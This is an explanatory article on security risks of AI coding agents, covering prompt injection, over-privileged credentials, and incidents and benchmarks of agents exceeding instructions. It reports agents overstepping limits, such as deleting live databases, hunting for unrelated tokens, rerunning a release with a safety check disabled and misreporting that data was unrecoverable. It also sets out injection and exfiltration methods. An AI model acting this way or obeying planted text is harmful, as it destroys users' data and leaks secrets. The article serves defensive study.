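# Prompt injection and over-privileged access in AI coding agents

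## What AI coding agents are and what they can do on a computer

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands to reach a goal someone has set. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are among the best known. While a chatbot answers a question about a faulty program with text that the person can copy over, an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program to test the change and tries again if it fails, often for many steps with nobody watching.

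An agent that works on somebody's computer usually has the same access to it as that person, and it decides what to do partly from text that other people wrote. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, the software around the model can have bugs, or the agent can make a mistake without any attacker involved. Any of these may lead to deleted files or stolen passwords, and the extent of the damage depends on what the agent can access.

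Programmers have taken up these tools quickly, though survey estimates of how many use them differ widely. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. The company, which also sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, more than double the 14% in 2025. Among developers alone, the share was 40%. A month or two of growth probably cannot explain the gap between the two surveys, but sampling may explain more of it. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, while Stack Overflow's annual survey relies on people who chose to take part and recruits them mainly through the site's own channels,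 as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarises the latest annual survey, which drew more than 30,000 people. It reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day, a percentage that leaves out everyone who uses neither.

### The agent loop

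A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does those things. The model requests them by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that tells the harness to run a command or fetch a web page, for example. The harness also enforces whatever permissions apply and supplies the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it generates its next step.

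Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one routine job through this machinery. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file that handles logins. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context.
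3. The model now asks to read two files, the login code and its tests. The harness adds the contents of both.
4. The model requests an edit to the login code and then a fresh run of the tests. All three pass.
5. The model replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. This reply contains no tool call, so the harness stops the loop and hands control back to the user.

The model chose this sequence as it went. It read those two files because of what the tests had printed, and different output would have led it to take different steps. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no limit on the number of rounds unless the developer adds one. The loop also continues when the harness blocks a tool call. The model receives the rejection as the result of that call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

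*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that after each tool call, OpenAI's Codex appends the output to everything that came before and sends the whole sequence to the model again. By the middle of a job, the user's request sits in the same sequence as error messages, documentation and files that strangers may have written. Codex labels the messages in its initial prompt with roles, which rank system and developer messages above the user's, and it marks tool output as tool output. These labels guide the model, but nothing outside it enforces them, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

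The context also has a maximum length. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, if a user starts by telling the agent to leave a certain folder alone, that instruction may be missing from the context later in the session.

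### What an agent can reach

When a person starts an agent in a terminal (the window for typing commands), the operating system generally treats the agent's commands as that person's own. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Claude Code can read the project folder where the user starts it, and files elsewhere with the user's permission. It can also use the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and a shell command can read any file the user's account can open. Limiting the agent's file-reading tool therefore does little to protect files unless something also checks the shell commands or a sandbox, a boundary outside the model, confines them.

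Those files include saved credentials. Developers commonly keep server login keys and tokens for cloud accounts and code repositories on their own disks so that they don't have to type a password each time. An agent may be able to use a credential without reading it, since a command that uploads code will often pick up the saved credential automatically. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested hijacked versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, and the assistants searched the disk for cloud credentials and login keys. They observe that the harm from a successful attack on a chatbot stays in the text, where the user can review and reject it. A coding agent, by contrast, acts with the developer's privileges on the developer's files and accounts.

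Coding agents can also use the network. They have built-in tools to search the web and fetch pages, and they can run shell commands that install packages or contact other machines. An agent can therefore take in text written by strangers and send out private data. With a browser extension, it can also operate a browser in which the user may already be signed in to email or company systems.

Users can give an agent more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides these tools, for example to query a database. Each server may give the agent access that the harness does not restrict. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

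Some of an agent's actions can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore an earlier version. These copies can't undo a deployment (the release of new software for live use) or changes to a remote database.

People usually ask their agents to do less than the agents could. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% used it for debugging, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. But an agent used only for debugging still has access to a live system if the credentials for that system are on the same laptop.

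### Kinds of agent

Code completion, the older technology, suggests the next few lines as a person types, and the person accepts or ignores them. It is not an agent, but product names obscure the difference because one name can cover both. GitHub Copilot, for example, became known for code completion and now also includes an agent.

The terminal and editor agents described so far run on the developer's own machine, usually with the developer nearby. Some also have a cloud version that runs on the provider's computers. The cloud version can't reach the user's personal files, but it still has whatever access to code and services the user grants it.

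Hosted vibe-coding platforms serve people who may not know how to program. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase in February 2025. Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) that people were applying it to every use of AI in programming, and he wanted to keep the narrower sense. That sense is also the useful one for security, because it identifies the cases where perhaps nobody has checked the code. On a hosted platform, the customer describes an application in a web browser and the platform's agent writes it. The platform typically also runs the application and stores its data. Anthropic's *Claude Code* mentions product managers, founders and operations teams who build working tools from plain-language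 descriptions. Many such users could not spot a security hole in the result. A flaw in the platform itself can also expose many customers at once.

Other agents work inside build pipelines, the automated services that test and publish software (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery). An event starts the agent, such as someone reporting a bug or proposing a change to the code. On a public project, that person can be a stranger. The agent may run with no one watching, and the pipeline may hold credentials to publish new versions to every user of the software.

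Always-on personal agents do much more than write code. They take requests through chat messages and may manage their owner's email, calendar and files, and much of what they read is unsolicited.

All of these except completion use largely the same underlying technology. Anthropic notes that Claude Code has the same loop and tools in every interface, while where the code runs and how the person interacts with it vary. Which credentials an agent holds and who can supply text that it reads are therefore better guides to its risk than the product's name.

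### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison, who popularised the term in 2022, modelled it on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program executes them. His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application to combine trusted and untrusted text. The developer writes a prompt, the application adds material from someone else, and the model receives the two together.

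In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the application, as a customer might with a shop's customer-service bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file in a code repository. Indirect injection is the main worry with coding agents because the user is normally the agent's owner and has no wish to attack it. The owner asks for something harmless and never sees the planted instructions.

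Jailbreaking is an attempt, typically by the user, to get past a model's safety training so that it produces something its maker has forbidden. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) objected that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters in practice because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse to upload a file or install a package, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. In a prompt injection, such an action is harmful because the wrong person asked for it.

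Sources differ, however, on how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Pillar Security points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two standard catalogues of attacks, from the security non-profit OWASP and the American research organisation MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists prompt injection and indirect prompt injection as separate entries and places only the former under misuse. A product that promises to protect against "prompt injection" may therefore protect against jailbreaks and little else.

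### Least privilege and the confused deputy

By the mid-1970s, computer scientists had published the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the permissions their task requires. This limits the harm from accidents as well as attacks. An agent repairing a project's login code needs to read and edit the project and run its tests. It does not need the keys to the company's servers or a signed-in browser, and if it has them, its access is over-privileged.

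The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

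No one had broken into the system. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A coding agent is in a similar position. It acts with its user's authority, but the instructions in its context may come from the user or from whoever wrote the last file it opened. The agent's position is arguably worse, because outsiders could give the compiler only a file name but can give the agent written instructions to do anything its tools allow.

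Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold another for its statistics, and it would have to choose one explicitly each time it wrote. Least privilege alone would have protected the billing records by limiting the compiler's licence to the single file it needed instead of a whole directory. But the statistics file would still have been exposed, because the compiler had to be able to write to it. Similarly, an agent repairing a login page must have permission to edit the login code, and planted instructions can make it use that permission to damage the code.

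## What broad permissions put at risk, even without an attacker

An agent can wreck its owner's work even if nobody has planted instructions in its context. It might misread a request, pick the wrong database or take a drastic shortcut. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything such a failure could harm.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

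- Overeager behaviour: the agent has the user's goal right but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it came across or deleting a file that seemed to be in the way.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges the blast radius, for example by treating a database that a whole team shares as a disposable test copy.
- Prompt injection: text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent.
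- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it checks every new model for it.

Broad permissions, unlike prompt injection, can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, and the examples it has adapted from the log come from ordinary work. One user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, searched configuration files for other credentials that might work. A third was releasing new software when a safety check failed, so it ran the release again with the check turned off.

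It is hard to say whether the cancelled job was overeager or a mistake, and it would make no difference to the colleague. The search for credentials matters more for permissions because it shows that an agent may look for saved passwords and tokens that the user never meant to give it.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a hosted vibe-coding platform, when its agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the live system. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, he had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

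All of those warnings were text in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. SaaStr says that the agent had direct access to the live data and that, to Lemkin's surprise, the development version and the published application shared a single database.

The agent told Lemkin afterwards that he could not restore the data, but he managed to. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which press reports repeated. A model generates such an explanation as it does any other text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The changes that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced are more informative because they deal mainly with access. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the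 agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

A deletion in April 2026 involved a credential whose owner had forgotten, or never knew, that it was dangerous. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that he was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

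It needed an access token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for every operation on the account. A single nine-second request deleted the live production database and apparently its backups. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

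Crane wrote his post before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered the database, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but he concedes that the company did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The company has now extended the delay to deletions requested by programs, and to the backups.

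Both the model's wrong guess and the token's broad permissions contributed to the failure. If the token could have managed only web addresses, the same guess would have produced an error message.

*Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), published by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, retells a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment in December 2025 while fixing a small bug. A tool that customers use to track their spending went down for thirteen hours in one Chinese region. Amazon replied that the involvement of AI was a coincidence and blamed "a misconfigured role", meaning a set of permissions. That explanation may well be right, and it describes over-privileged access. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems.

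*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies 547 confirmed safety failures that arose in normal use, drawn from 16,586 problem reports that users had filed on GitHub. It rates 326 of these failures as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. The damage can also be financial. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, and it chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

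*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving files, a mix of accidents and attacks. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues 487 events including the Replit deletion, treats agent failures as failures of the whole system, arising from the model's behaviour combined with its credentials and tools.

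### How often agents exceed their instructions

Incident reports leave out sessions that went well, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure this by giving agents harmless requests in disposable environments and recording any actions they take beyond what was asked.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 tasks of this kind for *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted this file. The researchers turned off the products' approval prompts and used fixed rules to classify a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read a sensitive file, beyond what the request authorised.

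Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were overeager 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that is more inclined to stop and ask, was overeager 0.2% to 4.5% of the time. The harness made a large difference even with the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged as overeager were false alarms, all from one type of task.

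*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping team, produced a different ranking. It found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and the worst combination of harness and model was OpenHands with GLM-5, at 57.2%. The 19.5% is not a typical rate, because the method deliberately spends more runs on the kinds of task that have already triggered this behaviour. In both benchmarks the harness matters more than the model, but the results give little basis for calling any particular harness safe.

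*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks, some of which involve planted instructions. In 186 tasks there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method, such as making a small change to a database, and a risky one, such as resetting all of it. On average, 68.3% of runs on these tasks were harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 60.2%. Another 241 tasks placed a warning in the project, for instance in a comment or a settings file, and on these the average was 82.5%.

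The gap between 68% and the single-digit rates in some of Qu's tests probably reflects how the researchers built and scored the tasks. SABER excludes runs where the model made no progress, and it counts unsafe recommendations as well as unsafe acts. Unlike most real requests, every task in these benchmarks contains a hazard by design. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often ordinary sessions go wrong, but they do show that agents frequently take a dangerous option when one is available.

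Much of what agents do beyond their instructions just creates clutter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. But it also reports that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks.

Vague requests increase the risk. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). They worded each task in 32 ways while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents acted on the wrong target or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Wrong targets came mainly from phrases that could fit several objects, like "the old one". Agents were barely less likely to act when the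 wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be hard to undo.

Newer products still have this problem. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max on 128 operations tasks in November 2026. When the request named its target, the agents tried to act outside the permitted scope in at most 3% of cases. When it gave only a range of ticket numbers and did not say whose files it meant, Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so in 31% of cases, and Codex did in 75%. The researchers then added to each request a sentence that named the permitted environment, owner and software component (for branch clean-ups, the protected branches replaced the component). In 384 new runs, no agent attempted anything out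 of scope.

How far the agents were at fault is debatable. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the original runs, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agents' tool output. An agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been given, but a careful colleague would ask before deleting files that might be someone else's.

Stating the limits clearly takes little effort and evidently helps, but there is reason to doubt that real users would match that perfect score.

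The researchers derived their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, but a user has to think of the right restriction beforehand. Qu, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether stating limits helps. On 76 hand-picked tasks, removing the statement of what the user had consented to raised the overeager rate of Claude Code running GLM-4.6 from zero to 17.1%. On their broader set of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Lemkin lost his database even though he had given eleven warnings.

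### The same mistake with three credentials

Suppose a company keeps three projects with one hosting service: a booking site, a payroll system and a public website. Each has a live database and a test database. A developer asks an agent to delete the booking site's test database, but the agent mistakenly writes a command that deletes every database its credential can reach.

| Credential | Databases within reach | Result |
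|---|---|---|
| Read-only, all projects | Six, for reading only | The service refuses the deletions and the company loses nothing |
| Full access to the booking project only | Two | The booking site loses its live data as well as its test data |
| Administrator | Six | All three projects lose everything, possibly including backups |

The model makes the same error each time. The read-only credential prevents any loss, but it also stops the agent from doing the job and still lets it copy the payroll records. The project credential protects payroll and the website, but not the live bookings, because they sit in the same project as the test data.

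A credential limited to the booking site's test environment would suit the task best, because the mistaken command would then delete exactly what the developer wanted deleted. PocketOS may have needed a limit that narrow. Its agent was working in staging when it deleted production data, so if both environments belonged to one project, a token limited to that project would still have allowed the deletion.

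### Why people grant wide access anyway

The developer in this example knew in advance what the agent had to delete, but the access that most requests require is harder to predict. An agent asked to fix a bug may need a new package, a settings file in another folder or the live system's error messages. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that programs read configuration from the user's own folders, package managers write to shared folders and people often work across several directories. A strict boundary around the project would therefore block a good deal of legitimate work.

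Each restriction also takes effort to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for every new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Asking the user to approve each step needs no configuration, but some people tire of the interruptions and turn the prompts off. Users face this inconvenience every day, while a deleted database seems a remote possibility.

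Vendors have similar reasons for issuing broad tokens. A missing permission causes an error that may make a customer give up, but customers don't notice when a token permits too much. Railway had also designed its interface for scripts that people write in advance, and Abdelwahab explains that it carried out the agent's request as it would have carried out a script's. That design was reasonable when a request to delete a database nearly always meant that a person had decided to delete it.

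Caution may reduce the amount of work agents finish by less than people fear. In the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the three more permissive products, which completed between 69.9% and 73.5%. The comparison slightly favors OpenHands because the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

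## Why models follow instructions planted in what they read

Prompt injection lets an outsider deliberately cause the kind of damage that happened without an attacker in the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. The outsider does this by putting instructions in text that an agent will read. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form.

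### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's file as one long sequence. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that a word such as "write" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. The model then uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one, and nothing in that calculation gives one part of the sequence authority over the rest.

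Role labels, such as those Codex adds, are meant to rank the parts of a prompt by authority, but a model follows that ranking only because it was trained to. Training doesn't enforce the ranking as strictly as an operating system enforces file permissions, so a model may ignore a planted command in one wording and follow it in another.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put the same passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from a user, and at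 most 20% that it came from a tool. These models therefore represent text that sounds like a user's request in much the same way as a real request.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts, the same command told an agent to send out a secret file, but the surrounding text varied. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70% when it scored the command as most like user text. The four models were moderate in size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better.

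Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, rather than by identifying where text came from. This suits coding agents poorly, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as an attack will do the same when the request comes from its owner.

### How researchers discovered it

The AI company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on GPT-3, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term, four months before he used it himself.

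The problem became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3. He asked the model to translate a sentence that was an instruction to ignore the translation request, and the model followed that instruction even when he warned in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Preamble published its own report ten days after that.

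In these early cases, the attacker was the user, and the victim was usually a company whose bot said something embarrassing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, recognized that this would change once applications began to fetch documents for their users. They put instructions in a web page open beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, and these steered the chatbot, often for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block similar text in a web page.

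Greshake and colleagues also built mock assistants with email, web access and a memory. Planted text made these assistants forward the attack to the user's contacts, collect new instructions from an attacker's server and reinfect themselves from their own saved notes. The researchers compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's code. Their attack on GitHub Copilot's code completion worked in small examples but lost much of its effect in larger programs, partly because the tool chose which snippets of code the model saw, whereas an agent typically opens whole files.

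### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The comparison with SQL injection brought hope that the same kind of fix would work. A website that looks up customers by name can use a parameterised query instead of pasting the visitor's text into a database command. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name. A strange name will match no customer.

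Willison wanted "parameterized prompts", which would give a model its instructions and its data as two separate inputs. One version of GPT-3 already accepted two inputs, but it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023 he thought parameterized prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build given how language models were designed at the time.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a database can tell a command from a value because SQL has a grammar, while English has no grammar that separates instructions from information. Developers also train models to follow instructions written in English. The paper lists older attacks that also passed off data as commands, such as the buffer overflow, in which oversized input spills into memory that controls a program. Engineers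 contained those attacks by changing how systems handle data, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns that many security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they know SQL injection so well, and so expect a complete fix. Such a fix would have to enforce a distinction between data and instructions, but he argues that a model makes no such distinction because "there is only ever 'next token'".

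David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem. Engineers can fix a program like Tymshare's compiler, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its builders can only make attacks less likely and limit what a successful attack can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests, the job may not suit a language model. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software.

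The SQL comparison is still useful for explaining the cause of prompt injection. It misleads people about the cure.

### Why coding is a hard case

The NCSC's example of an injection is a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's software to approve the candidate. A CV has no legitimate reason to contain instructions, so the software could at least treat any it finds there as suspicious.

Software projects contain many legitimate instructions. A README, the file that introduces a project, lists the packages to install and the commands to run. An error message may include the command that will fix the error. Many projects also have a file of instructions written for coding agents. A user who asks an agent to get a project running expects it to follow the README, so an agent that ignored every instruction it found in a file would be useless.

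The agent therefore has to judge whether following an instruction would serve its user, which can be hard. In August 2026, Willison described a package whose documentation asks people to use a helper program to download extra files before they run the package's tests. The helper program is malicious, but the request looks like ordinary setup and might well fool a human developer. Willison doubted that Claude Code's approval classifier, the second model that vets the agent's actions, could catch it.

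Planted text can also do harm without giving any orders. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that current defences look for instructions, so a false statement that contains none can get past them. Such statements don't always mislead models. The paper cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. An agent is more exposed when it has no easy way to check a claim. If a file falsely describes a folder as obsolete, an agent told to tidy up might delete the folder even though the file doesn't tell it to.

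### The lethal trifecta

A model may follow text an attacker has planted. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let the attacker steal data when it does: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

A bug report from a stranger could contain a planted request for the developer's cloud keys, which an agent would read while fixing the bug. Removing any one of the three elements stops the theft but also limits what the agent can do.

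| Element removed | Why the theft fails | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent may obey, but it has no keys to send | Work that needs credentials or confidential code |
| Untrusted content | The planted text never reaches the model | Strangers' bug reports, web pages and unfamiliar packages |
| A way to send data out | The agent may collect the keys, but they stay on the machine | Web access, downloads and uploads of code |

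A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually has all three parts of the trifecta. In 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Willison describes how a web page disguised as an integration guide got the agent to collect credentials and code and send them out through its browser. A single tool can also supply the whole trifecta. For example, a GitHub MCP server could read public bug reports and private repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

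Software makers usually respond to such findings by blocking the routes by which data can leave, which Willison considers the easiest element to restrict without making a system far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this for ChatGPT by limiting outgoing requests. It does not stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting its answers.

Ways for data to leave are easy to overlook, though. Any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. In July 2026 a researcher extracted a user's name, city and employer from Claude's chat product despite restrictions on which addresses it could visit. Anthropic has since closed that gap. Data also has to be kept from leaving after the agent finishes, because even an agent with no network access could write a password into a file that the developer later publishes.

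The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker needs neither secrets nor a network connection to delete a project or insert a security flaw into its code. Untrusted content and an agent with permission to delete or edit its files are enough. Greshake and colleagues had already listed other such harms, such as giving the user a false summary or making the model too slow to use. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, called the trifecta and Meta's related Rule of Two "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" but said that attacks had worked with only two of the three properties present.

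### Whether the problem is permanent

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. Some researchers have tried to prove this.

The proof by Pant and colleagues starts from how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representations. The answer depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

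½ × (1 − TV).

With a distance of 0.98, for example, the guesser is wrong once in 100 guesses. The error reaches zero only when the two kinds of text are completely separated, which is impossible at the level of single tokens because both use the same words. The proof assumes that they also overlap in the later stages of the model, where context has altered the representations. The experiments by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible.

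The theorem concerns only a guarantee that disguising a piece of text, without changing its meaning, will never change the model's decisions about tool calls and other sensitive actions. A model that obeyed every planted command, however disguised, would satisfy that guarantee. The proof does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which something outside the model authorises its actions.

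*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged, because some safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to that boundary. Such a filter therefore cannot make every prompt safe. The result does not apply to filters that reject suspicious text instead of rewriting it, though these will sometimes reject harmless text.

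Neither proof shows how often attacks succeed. Narisetty and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, which does not mean that they always fail.

Developers could also change the design of models. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that a word is represented by different numbers in a document than in an instruction. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its initial training, and the altered models separated instructions from data better even without safety training. The two kinds of text probably still mix in later stages, so this is unlikely to guarantee separation. Someone also has to decide what counts as data, which is difficult for a README because it is both data and instructions.

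There is a good case that better models will make successful injections rare. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. No worker would do it, even though the order and the demand arrive through the same channel. This suggests that good judgement can provide a lot of protection without any strict separation of channels.

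Recent models seem to be improving. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, which uses an approval classifier. The following month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the malicious site. Even a model that reliably ignored planted instructions could still be misled by what it found.

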